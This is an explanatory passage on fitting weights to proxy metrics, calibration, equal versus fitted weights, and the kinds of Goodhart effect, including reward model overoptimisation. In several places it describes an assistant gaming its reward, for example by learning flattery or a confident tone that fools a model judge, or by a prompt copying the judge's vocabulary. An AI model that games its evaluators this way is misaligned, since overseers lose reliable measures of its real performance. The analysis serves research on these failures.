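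In Chou's simulation, true effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the proxy and 0.1 on the north star, with a correlation of 0.8. The variance across users is 25 for the proxy and 16 for the north star, with a covariance of 8. With these values and z = 1.645, the formula gives the proxy a weight of 0.93 with 1,000 users per arm and 0.21 with 10,000. The proxy tracks the north star equally well in both cases, so its weight falls only because the team can measure the north star more precisely with more users.

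The proxy also contributes more to the blend than the north star does, despite its smaller weight, because effects on the proxy are typically larger. A typical true effect on the proxy adds 0.21 × 1 = 0.21 to the blend, while a typical true effect on the north star adds 0.79 × 0.1 = 0.08.

The simulation also shows a risk in using the proxy alone. When a change has no effect on the north star, a team that decides by the north star ships it 5% of the time. A team that decides by the proxy ships it more often, and the rate rises as experiments get larger, because larger experiments detect movements in the proxy that don't carry over to the north star.

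At Netflix, Chou applied the formula to 15 experiments with 50 treatment arms, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays. At the median size of five million users per arm, the best blend put 52% of the weight on clicks and 48% on plays. Below about two million users, all the weight went to clicks, and at 25 million, about 90% went to plays. Blends that used both metrics had a higher expected return than either metric alone, but those returns come from the same fitted model that chose the weights, so they aren't an independent test of the blend.

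The formula assumes that true effects follow a normal distribution centred on zero and that experiments are independent draws from one population. Chou repeated the simulation with more extreme effects and reached the same broad conclusions. The procedure also requires positive weights, so an analyst who gets a negative weight drops that metric and refits. If a proxy began to move against the north star metric, the procedure could only reduce its weight to zero.

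### Preferences between pairs

Many outcomes have no natural number attached. It is hard to say that an answer is worth 7.3, but easier to say which of two answers is better. The usual way to fit weights to such comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have composite scores S₁ and S₂, the model gives

probability that the first wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(S₁ − S₂))

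The analyst picks the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose the weights are 1.2 for the expert check and 0.4 for thumbs-ups. If one answer is one standard deviation better than another on the check and one worse on thumbs-ups, its weighted score is 0.8 higher, which corresponds to a predicted 69% chance that reviewers would prefer it.

Pairs of answers to the same question have an advantage over the firm's phone calls, because the question's difficulty affects both answers equally and cancels out when they are compared. The weights then depend on what distinguishes one answer from another, which is what matters when the assistant chooses between drafts.

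But the model makes strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four: preferences are transitive, a single number determines them, only the difference between the two scores matters, and the choices are independent, with no differences between annotators. People often violate these. If half the reviewers want short answers and half want thorough ones, the fitted weight on length could be near zero, which suits neither group. The weights are also now fitted to reviewers' preferences instead of the original target outcome. A reviewer comparing two answers can't know which problem will still be solved in a month, and if reviewers enjoy flattery, weights that fit their choices accurately will reward it.

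*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that knowing which answer won isn't enough to work out which criteria were met, even though the scores on each criterion determine the winner. To fit weights on separate criteria, a developer therefore needs both the comparisons and a score for every answer on every criterion.

OpenAI fitted weights to data for safety training in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). The researchers broke the company's rules for refusing requests into simple statements, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". A language model estimated the probability that each statement was true of an answer. The reward was a weighted sum of these probabilities and some broader categories, with about 20 terms for each type of response. The researchers added it to the score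 of an existing reward model trained only on helpfulness.

Mu and colleagues had a model write answers of known quality, then fitted the weights so that the total reward ranked those answers correctly. For a request that the assistant should refuse, the answers might be one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one answer containing the forbidden material. On a measure that combines safety with not refusing harmless requests, the model trained with this reward scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback and 95.8 for one trained only to be helpful.

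These weights count as learned because a procedure computed them, but the ranking it fitted them to came from OpenAI's own policy. Fitting therefore could not show that a rule in the policy was mistaken, for example if a different kind of refusal would have served users in distress better.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, fits its weights to results instead. A stronger "teacher" model writes the criteria for judging a partly finished coding task and proposes weights for them, but the paper reports that these weights "can overemphasize secondary behaviors". The method therefore keeps the criteria fixed and searches for weights that rank earlier attempts at the same task in the same order as their final scores. It limits how many criteria can have a weight above zero, and it varies the criterion scores during the search so that errors by the judging model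 affect the result less.

### Calibration

A composite can rank conversations well while its scores mean nothing in themselves. Calibration maps a score to the outcome expected at that score. Suppose the firm phones 100 customers at each of five composite scores, measured in standard deviations from the average, and records how many problems stayed solved. Three common methods turn the results into a curve:

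| Composite score | Solved | Linear | Logistic | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 30% | 33% | 31% | 30% |
| −1 | 54% | 46% | 46% | 52% |
| 0 | 50% | 60% | 62% | 52% |
| 1 | 80% | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| 2 | 85% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| 4 | no calls | 114% | 95% | 85% |

Linear calibration draws the straight line that best fits the points. Logistic calibration, often called Platt scaling, fits an S-shaped curve that stays between 0 and 100%. Both methods estimate only two numbers, so they work with few labels but can miss the true shape. Isotonic calibration assumes only that a higher score never means a worse outcome. Where the data don't fit that assumption, as at −1 and 0, it pools neighbouring groups and uses their average. It follows the data closely but needs more labels to do so reliably.

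The last row matters most for optimisation because a system trained to raise the composite will produce scores in this region. Nobody phoned a customer with a score of 4, and the three methods' answers there differ by as much as 29 percentage points, with one of them impossible. The firm therefore needs new labels for customers with such scores.

Calibrating the composite doesn't change its ranking, apart from ties, because all three curves go up. Calibrating each proxy before combining them can change the ranking. For example, suppose the share of solved problems rises steeply between expert marks of 60 and 80 and then levels off. Raising the mark from 90 to 100 then adds little to the composite if the mark is calibrated, but as much as raising it from 60 to 70 if the mark is raw.

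The firm still has to fit weights after calibrating each proxy, because adding the separate predictions counts the overlap between proxies twice. If a conversation is one standard deviation above average on both A and B, adding their separate predictions gives 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, but the fitted weights give 0.49 + 0.35, or about 0.85.

The same care applies when a language model does the scoring. Mu and colleagues labelled 518 answers by hand to tune the instructions for their grading model. Average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest grader to 94% for the largest. A developer also needs to know how often the grader makes each kind of error, because passing bad answers raises the score and failing good ones lowers it.

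Suppose human labels show that a model judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. If it passes 69% of a new batch, the share of good answers is (0.69 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 70%. Epidemiologists have used this correction for imperfect medical tests since the 1970s. It works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. If the assistant learns a confident tone that leads the judge to pass 50% of bad answers, a batch with the same 70% of good answers will have a pass rate of 78%, and the old correction will give 83%. The firm would see a 13-point improvement that did not happen, and only fresh human labels would reveal the error.

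### Weights from agreement among proxies

Some methods called "learned" use no outcome labels. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) lists correlations among the criteria as one source of criterion weights in language-model training, alongside designers' choices and preference data. The idea is that if every proxy imperfectly measures the same thing, one that agrees with the rest is probably a good one.

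*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) weights scoring functions by their agreement with one another in an automated search for better algorithms. Language models wrote 42 scoring functions, and each function ranked the 414 algorithms the search had produced. A function's weight is its median rank agreement with the other functions (or zero if that is negative), multiplied by 0.9 for each round of the search since the function was created. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this method can't distinguish an informative majority from "an echo chamber of redundant proxies".

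The support firm could easily build such an echo chamber. Suppose it adds two more satisfaction ratings, for a total of three alongside the expert check. The ratings correlate at 0.8 with each other, 0.3 with the expert check and 0.5 with the target outcome. Median agreement with the other metrics is therefore 0.3 for the expert check and 0.8 for each satisfaction rating. Scaling these values to a total of 1 gives the expert check a weight of 0.11 and the three ratings a combined weight of 0.89. The resulting composite correlates at 0.59 with the target outcome, worse than the expert check alone. Least squares on outcome labels would give the expert check slightly more weight than the three ratings combined, raising the composite's correlation to 0.70.

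Flattery would make this worse. It raises all three ratings together, so they agree even more and their weights go up as they stop tracking solved problems. No amount of extra data on the four proxies would expose the error, because the proxies share it, but a few dozen phone calls to check whether problems were solved might.

To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues had another language model review the scoring functions and raise or lower their weights. The algorithms solve logic puzzles, so the researchers could also check the results directly by verifying how large a puzzle each one handles. Two searches with the full method reached puzzles of 1,280 and 1,810 variables. A search with agreement weights but without the reviewing model reached 905. Two searches that used a single scoring function chosen by an expert reached 2,560 and 640, the best and worst results of the five.

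## When do simple weights predict as well as fitted ones?

Equal weights predict about as well as fitted ones when every weight has the right sign, the proxies tend to rise and fall together, and there are few outcome labels per proxy. Psychologists found this in the 1970s when comparing formulas with expert judgement, and economists have found much the same when combining forecasts.

### Judges, formulas and random weights

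The psychologist Robyn Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, distinguishes proper from improper linear models. In a proper model, a procedure such as least squares picks the weights that best predict the outcome. An improper model gets its weights some other way, perhaps from someone's intuition or a random draw, or by making them all equal. He compares the two on four sets of data:

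- Diagnoses: 29 clinical psychologists saw 11 personality-test scores for each of 861 psychiatric patients, and predicted whether the later diagnosis would be neurosis or psychosis.
- Grades: 80 students at the University of Illinois and 41 at the University of Oregon predicted the first-year grades of 90 Illinois graduate students from 10 measures, including test scores and ratings by peers.
- Faculty ratings: an Oregon admissions committee assessed applicants, and staff later rated the 111 who enrolled. The formulas used a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college.
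- Ellipses: experimenters gave each ellipse a value that depended on its size, shape and greyness, and people learned to estimate it from feedback.

The table gives each method's correlation with the true outcome.

| Task | Judges | Model of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
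| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

A model of a judge is a regression that predicts the judge's answers and stands in for the judge. These models beat the judges every time, probably because they apply the same weights to every case, while people are inconsistent. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan produced the random weights by standardising the variables, fixing the sign of each weight and drawing its size at random, 10,000 times per task. The last column comes from cross-validation, which fits the weights on some cases and tests them on others.

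Equal weights beat the judges in every row, although the committee's 0.19 comes from only 23 students. The evidence that equal weights beat regression is weaker. Both grades rows cover the same 90 students, so only three datasets allow a comparison. Equal weights predicted better on the two small datasets, but on the large one they explained 12% of the variation in diagnoses, compared with 21% for regression.

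Dawes claims that people are good at choosing variables but bad at combining them. He supports this with a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the overall severity. The overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival.

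The claim about combining has better support, because the judges and the formulas worked from the same information. The claim about choosing rests on the success of formulas that used variables experts had chosen, but none of these comparisons tested those variables against ones chosen another way.

Random weights also did better than the models of judges in three of the five rows, so the judges' weights added little beyond the right direction for each variable. But researchers inferred those weights from the judges' predictions about individual cases rather than eliciting them through a procedure such as swing weighting, which might have produced better weights.

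### The flat optimum

Weights can be some way from the best ones without much loss of accuracy. In the support firm's example, different weights on the expert check (A) and thumbs-ups (B) give these correlations between the composite and the target outcome:

| Weight on A : weight on B | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 3 : 1 | 0.670 |
| 2 : 1 | 0.683 |
| 1.4 : 1 (least squares) | 0.687 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.682 |
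| 1 : 2 | 0.643 |
| 1 : −1 | 0.085 |

Weights close to the best ones predict almost as well because the loss in explained variation grows with the square of the error in the weights. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) shows this for a single standardised predictor. If the best weight is 0.9 and an analyst uses 0.8, the loss is 0.1², or 1% of the variation in the outcome. The firm's least-squares weights are 0.49 and 0.35, so using 0.42 for both changes each weight by only 0.07. The composite then explains 46.5% of the variation in outcomes instead of 47.2%.

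A flat optimum also means that very different weights can predict equally well. Waller points out in *Fungible weights in multiple regression* that, with three or more predictors, there are infinitely many sets of weights for any level of accuracy below the best. An analyst therefore can't conclude that a proxy is important just because it has a large weight in a composite that predicts well.

Wainer tried to put a general limit on the loss from equal weights. He assumed k uncorrelated, standardised predictors whose best weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75, and calculated that using 0.5 for all of them would lower the explained share of the variation by less than k/96 on average. He concluded that prediction very rarely requires unequal weights.

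Wainer's calculation is wrong because it averages the squared error over the interval without dividing by the interval's width of 0.5. Dividing doubles the limit to k/48. *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting* (Rozeboom, 1979) credits J. E. Laughlin with publishing a correction in 1978 and adds a more serious objection. When predictors are uncorrelated, each explains a share of the variation equal to its squared weight. If the weights average 0.5, each predictor explains more than 25% on average, so four would explain more than 100%. Wainer's assumptions can therefore hold for at most three predictors.

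Rozeboom offers an approximation that works for any number of predictors:

squared correlation ≈ 1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

The left-hand side is the squared correlation between the equally weighted composite and the best one. On the right, v is the standard deviation of the best weights divided by their average, so it measures how unequal they are. Cronbach's alpha, written α, approaches 1 when there are many correlated predictors. For the support firm, v² is 0.03 and α is 0.46, which gives 0.985. With 20 proxies whose average correlation is 0.2, even quite unequal weights (v² = 0.5) give 0.92.

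The approximation fails when the proxies form clusters. Suppose the firm has ten correctness checks and ten satisfaction ratings. Proxies within each cluster correlate at 0.5, but the two clusters are unrelated. If only correctness predicts the outcome, equal weights put half the composite on irrelevant ratings. The approximation gives 0.88, but the true value is 0.5. Rozeboom provides a separate worst-case formula for clusters. He saw little reason to favour equal weights in general, though he agreed that "second-digit precision in item weighting is generally a waste of effort".

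### How many labels does fitting need?

So far we have assumed the best weights are known exactly, but a real firm has to estimate them from a sample. Equal weights are usually a little wrong, but they don't vary from sample to sample because they don't depend on the data. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) describes the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Fitted weights predict better once there is enough data to make their sampling error smaller than the fixed error of equal weights.

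For ranking, sampling error costs fitted weights about

(k − 1)(1 − R²) / n

of the variation in the outcome. Here k is the number of proxies, n is the number of labels and R² is the share of variation that the best weights would explain. The formula has k − 1 instead of k because only the ratios between weights affect a ranking.

For the support firm, fitting the weights on n labelled phone calls lowers the expected correlation with the target outcome by 0.53/n relative to the best possible weights, while equal weights lower it by 0.007. The two methods therefore do equally well at about 74 calls. With 30 calls, the fitted composite would have an average correlation of about 0.67, worse than the 0.682 from equal weights. With 300 calls it would reach about 0.686, so the firm's few hundred labels are enough for fitting to do slightly better.

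Published rules for when fitted weights predict better than simple ones usually state a ratio of observations to predictors. Dawes, drawing on several simulation studies, says the ratio should be as high as 15 or 20 to 1 before fitted weights do better than equal ones on new cases. In *The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions*, Dana and Dawes (2004) computed weights from small samples of large real and synthetic datasets, then tested them on the full datasets. They advise against regression unless there are more than 100 observations per predictor or the prediction error is extremely small by social-science standards, as quoted in Minimally Sufficient's *Notes on "The Superiority of Simple Alternatives to Regression for Social Science Predictions"* (2018).

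*Simpler Isn't Better* (Nelson, 2018) partly repeated that study with simulated data restricted to conditions plausible in the social sciences. Equal weights could perform quite differently under those conditions, and Nelson recommends keeping least squares unless a researcher has strong prior knowledge of how the variables are related.

These rules can conflict because the number of labels at which fitted weights start to beat equal weights depends on how unequal the best weights are. Suppose ten proxies with the best weights would explain 25% of the variation in the outcome. If equal weights would explain 20%, fitting breaks even at about 135 labels, or 14 per proxy. If equal weights would explain 24.5%, fitting needs about 1,350 labels to break even, or 135 per proxy, but the choice hardly matters because even perfect weights would add only half a percentage point.

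### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists often have several forecasts of the same quantity, such as next quarter's growth, and combine them into one. A simple average often does better than a combination that gives more weight to the more accurate forecasts, even though the weighted combination should do better in theory. James Stock and Mark Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, after they found it in forecasts of output growth for seven countries. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports the same pattern in many later studies and simulations.

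When simple weights predict as well as fitted ones, the usual explanation is estimation error in the fitted weights. Suppose two unbiased forecasts have error variances of 4 and 5, with a covariance of 2. The best weights are 0.6 and 0.4, which give a combined error variance of 3.20, while a simple average gives 3.25. Estimating the weights from n past quarters adds about 3.2/n to the variance, which outweighs the 0.05 improvement until there are about 64 quarters, or 16 years, of past forecasts.

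Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis made this argument in 2009, focusing on cases where the best weights are equal or nearly equal. If they are exactly equal, estimating them can only add error. Gerda Claeskens and colleagues added in 2016 that estimated weights are random. If the weights are correlated with the forecasts, combining unbiased forecasts can produce a biased forecast, and its variance can be larger than with fixed weights.

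Many comparisons are also too noisy to show which weights are better. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that two combinations of the same forecasting models share the errors in estimating those models. These errors can hide even large differences due to the weights. So fitted weights may be better even when a test finds no significant advantage for them.

American presidential elections are an extreme case of limited data, because a forecaster in 2012 had only 16 earlier post-war elections to learn from. Andreas Graefe compared equal weights with the fitted weights in nine established election models. According to his abstract, quoted in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science), equal weights reduced forecast error by 4% on average across ten elections. An equally weighted model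 with the variables from all nine models had 29% less error than the most accurate regression. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from using more variables, which equal weights make possible when there are too few elections to estimate a weight for each variable.

*The Simulacrum* (2026), a more recent proposal, avoids estimating weights from a single short history by training a neural network on simulated time series, where the true process is known. The network learns to combine forecasts before it receives any real data. Its weights are good for the simulated series, but whether they suit a real series depends on how closely that series resembles the simulations.

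### Hospital star ratings

The US government has replaced fitted weights with simple averages in its hospital ratings. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the Medicare insurance programme, has given hospitals an overall rating of one to five stars since 2016. It originally sorted the quality measures into seven groups, such as mortality, safety and readmissions, and scored each group with a latent-variable model. In this model, all the measures in a group reflect one hidden quality. Each measure has a loading, which works like a weight and is based on how the measures vary together across hospitals.

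These loadings could change sharply when CMS updated the data. PSI-90, a composite of several complications, had dominated the safety group's score. In the July 2018 results that hospitals previewed, complications after hip and knee replacements dominated instead, and CMS postponed the release. A hospital trying to improve its rating could not predict which measure would matter most.

In its hospital outpatient payment rule for 2021, CMS replaced the latent-variable model with simple averages of standardised measures, which it considered easier to understand and more predictable. Each safety measure now makes up 20% of the safety score for a hospital that reports five, and 12.5% for one that reports eight. CMS still sets the weight of each group of measures by hand, at 22% each for mortality, safety, readmissions and patient experience, and 12% for timely and effective care.

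The old loadings were estimated from agreement among the measures, not from a separate outcome such as patients' long-term health. The case is good evidence that fitted loadings can be unstable, but it doesn't compare equal weights with weights from a regression on outcome labels.

### When equal weights fail

Equal weights depend on someone getting each metric's direction right. In the support firm's example, reversing the sign on thumbs-ups cuts the composite's correlation with the target outcome from 0.682 to 0.085. Wainer advises leaving out any predictor whose direction is unknown.

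The proxies should also be positively correlated with each other once each is scored so that higher is better. Dawes notes that if X and Y are uncorrelated, the composites X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80. If X and Y correlate at −0.7, the two composites correlate at only 0.23, so the choice of weights matters much more. Selection can cause negative correlations. If a university admits applicants with either high grades or high test scores, the two may be negatively correlated among its students even if they are positively correlated among applicants.

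Equal weights can also count the same thing twice. In the 1970s, Denver's police wanted to replace their bullets, and officials disagreed about how to weigh a bullet's stopping power, the severity of the injuries it causes, and its danger to bystanders. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman suggested equal weights and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets. The city accepted a bullet that scored better than the existing one on all three measures. But the ratings for injury and danger to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights gave this shared factor about twice the influence of stopping power. Dawes adds that all but eight bullets were worse overall than some other bullet, so any sensible weights would have picked one of those eight.

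With equal weights, a proxy that stops predicting the target outcome also keeps its weight until someone notices and removes it. Suppose thumbs-ups stop tracking solved problems but still correlate at 0.3 with the expert check. The equally weighted composite's correlation with the target outcome falls from 0.68 to 0.37, much worse than the 0.6 from the expert check alone. Least squares would reduce the weight on thumbs-ups, but only if the firm collected new labels and fitted again.

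A proxy that stops tracking the outcome does less damage when it is one of many. If ten proxies each correlate at 0.4 with the outcome and 0.3 with each other, their average correlates at 0.66 with the outcome. If one proxy stops tracking the outcome, the average's correlation falls to 0.59, and removing that proxy raises it to 0.65. Several proxies failing together would do more damage, and that could easily happen if they all depend on users' approval. *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World* (2026) cautions that the research on equal weights does not by itself establish that simple linear models predict better in unfamiliar conditions.

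Weights that predict equally well can also have different effects in training. The support firm would get almost the same accuracy by weighting its two proxies equally (0.682) as by giving the expert check twice the weight of thumbs-ups (0.683). But the flattery in the earlier example, which added 0.8 standard deviations to thumbs-ups, would raise the equally weighted composite by 0.50 of its standard deviations and the other composite by 0.32. The firm would have almost no reason to prefer either set of weights based on its labelled conversations, although equal weighting rewards flattery about 50% more.

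## Which Goodhart effects can better weights correct?

Better weights can correct for random error in a proxy, and weights fitted to experiments can avoid rewarding things that accompany success without causing it. But a constant weight can't represent a proxy whose increases help up to a point and then do harm. People may also change their behavior in response to the weights, which changes the data that any fit relies on.

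### Regressional: random error in the proxy

Suppose a proxy X equals the target outcome G plus an error Z that is independent of G, and all three average zero. The best straight-line prediction of G multiplies X by the covariance of G and X, divided by the variance of X. Because Z is independent of G, that covariance is simply the variance of G. The multiplier, called the shrinkage factor, is therefore

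Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(Z))

If the outcome G and the error Z vary equally, the factor is 0.5. An answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that this formula is exact if G and Z are both normally distributed, and nearly right if G is normal and Z stays within a narrow range.

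With several proxies, least squares also gives less weight to the noisier ones. If two proxies each equal the outcome plus independent error, with an outcome variance of 1 and error variances of 1 and 4, the fitted weights are 0.44 and 0.11.

If the proxies and the outcome are jointly normal, the fitted composite is also calibrated, so even the top scorers do as well on average as their scores predict. If the support firm uses its fitted weights to pick the highest-scoring of 100 answers, the winner's score will average 1.72, and its outcome will average 1.72 standard deviations above the mean. If the firm scores answers by the plain average of the two standardised proxies, the winner's score will average 2.02 but its outcome only 1.71. With the hand-set weights, the firm gets answers that are almost as good, but the scores overestimate their outcomes, which the firm can fix by calibrating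 the score.

Neither method reaches 2.51, the average the firm would get by choosing on the true outcome. *Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat ("just use Bayes!"), while Manheim and Garrabrant say it cannot be avoided. These claims concern different losses, since good weights can stop the score from overstating the outcome, but the firm needs proxies with less noise to recover the missing 0.79.

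### When extreme errors are common

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. When errors are normal, a very high score usually comes from a good outcome plus some error in its favor, but when errors are heavy-tailed, it usually comes from an ordinary outcome plus one enormous error.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, analyze how the average outcome of accepted cases changes as the minimum score for acceptance rises, assuming that error and outcome are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed (in a slightly stricter sense than the standard one) and the outcome has a sufficiently lighter tail, this average approaches the average for all cases. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the outcome has no upper limit, the average outcome of accepted cases rises without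 limit.

Reweighting doesn't solve this problem. Halving a proxy's weight halves its errors, but a large enough error will still dominate the highest composite scores. Only a weight of zero prevents that, and it also discards the proxy's information. Capping the proxy's value works better, although Kwa and colleagues warn against doing so when the target outcome is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to pursue huge gains or avoid huge losses.

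Developers training language models often penalise KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the original model's. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the original model's scores are heavy-tailed, some models have arbitrarily high average scores with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for t of 1 or more. The average score is 1.5. Scores above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers, and they average 1,500. A model that produces them once in a thousand answers doubles the average score to 3, even though the other 99.9% of its answers are no better than before. This takes a KL divergence of only 0.013. With normally distributed scores of the same spread, the same rise would need a divergence of 1.5, over 100 times as much.

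The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models (models trained on people's comparisons to score answers) and found mostly light tails. They then searched for token sequences that one of the models scored highly. The best sequence was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a divergence of 13.35, and doing so would raise average reward by less than 0.03.

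Selection can also fail with light-tailed error if the error depends on the outcome. In a counterexample from the same paper, the error averages zero at every level of the outcome but can be large only for middling outcomes. The highest scores then belong to middling cases, so stricter selection never leads to outstanding ones.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes making a rare answer much more likely far more heavily. They trained a language model on a small reward model's scores and judged the results with a stronger reward model. To create heavy tails, they raised the small model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping their signs, so every answer kept its rank. Under the KL penalty, the stronger model's scores rose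 and then collapsed while the training score generally kept rising. Under the Rényi penalty, the stronger model's scores typically rose and levelled off. Because the tails were artificial, the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary reward models have this problem.

### Extremal: leaving the range of the data

Let X be the length of an answer in hundreds of words, and suppose that

outcome = X − 0.1X²

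The slope is 1 − 0.2X. At 100 words it is 0.8, so slightly longer answers are better. At 500 words it is zero and the outcome peaks at 2.5. At 1,200 words the outcome is −2.4, which is worse than giving no answer. The proxy point, beyond which raising the proxy lowers the outcome, is therefore 500 words.

If all the labelled answers are about 100 words long, least squares gives length a weight of 0.8. This weight is correct for those answers, but the fitted line predicts an outcome of 9.7 at 1,200 words. An assistant trained on this composite will keep writing longer answers, because a constant positive weight rewards every extra word equally.

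Refitting changes the weight but doesn't solve the problem. If the new labels come from answers spread evenly around 700 words, the weight becomes −0.4. The negative sign is right for those answers, but an assistant trained with this weight will shorten its answers until it writes nothing. If the labels cover 0 to 1,000 words evenly, the fitted weight is zero, even though length determines the outcome in this example.

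The firm could add X² to the composite, and with the right data least squares would find the exact weights of 1 and −0.1. Suppose the outcome labels have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With answers of 50 to 150 words, the firm would need about 72,000 labels to distinguish the −0.1 from zero at two standard errors. With answers spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 words, it would need about ten. A manager who knows that nobody reads 1,200 words could simply set a length limit.

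Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of failure, where the relation holds throughout but the fitted model is too simple, from a change of regime, where the relation itself differs at extreme values. For example, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. No model, however flexible, could learn this from any amount of data from ordinary days.

### Measurements of overoptimisation

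Reward models can represent curves, so they test whether flexible fitting is enough. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to measure the "true" score cheaply. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the larger model's choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised against these proxies by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

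The true score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the true score's gain followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula is the length example with d in place of X. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000.

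Random error that meets the assumptions of the shrinkage formula could slow the rise in the true score but could never make the score fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall, and the β term, mainly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the true score fell more slowly.

They also calculated the effect of splitting the same total distance d into k equal rounds and training a new reward model on fresh labels for each. If α and β stay the same, this adds β × d × log k to the final true score under reinforcement learning. Retraining thus offsets the extremal loss but not the regressional loss, and going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains from repeated retraining.

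Later work has found the same pattern without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three methods to train summarisation models directly on people's comparisons. With all three, allowing a larger KL divergence improved the summaries up to a point and then made them worse, as judged by GPT-4.

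Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional labels help. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The largest true gain from best-of-n, with n up to 8,192, grew linearly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Multiplying M by 500 across this range raises √(log M) by only 40%. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well, but growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every test.

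Aouad and colleagues' theory implies that developers should let the permitted KL divergence grow only as fast as log M. In their experiment, however, they located each peak using the large model's scores. A developer who has only the proxy can't see where the peak is. Aouad and colleagues have not yet repeated the test with human preferences.

### Causal: predicting is different from changing

The right weight for a proxy can be high when predicting outcomes and zero when deciding how to improve them. Suppose an answer's length is the sum of its informativeness and its wordiness, which are independent and each have a variance of 1. Suppose also that the outcome equals informativeness. Least squares then gives length a weight of 0.5, which is right for predicting how well last week's answers worked. Padding every answer by 2 units would raise the composite's predicted outcome by 1 but leave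 the actual outcome unchanged.

A constant weight can fix the padding problem because the correct weight on length is zero. Least squares will find this weight if the firm can measure informativeness directly and includes it in the regression. Otherwise, the firm can pad a random half of its answers and compare the results, just as fitting to treatment effects can expose clickbait.

The experiment's result applies only to the change it tested. Telling the assistant to explain each step would also lengthen its answers, and might solve more problems. The weight on length therefore depends on what the firm expects to make answers longer. The firm also needs separate weights for prediction, where a weight of zero on length would discard useful information.

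Automated systems can also find the equivalent of padding. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revised prompt that copied the judging model's preferred vocabulary. This raised the pass rate for the evaluated model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%, but that model's precision at identifying defects did not change.

### Adversarial: people respond to the weights

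In the adversarial case, people who know or guess the weights change the data, as the contractor does by begging for thumbs-ups. Weights fitted to earlier labels don't account for this response, and a manager who lowers a weight in advance has to predict how strong the response will be. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture this effect, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

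### The same error can harm one search method more than another

Whether an error in the composite does damage also depends on how the firm searches for high scores. Wahi shows this with an exact calculation for an imaginary system that has five possible outputs:

| Output | Starting frequency | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
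| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
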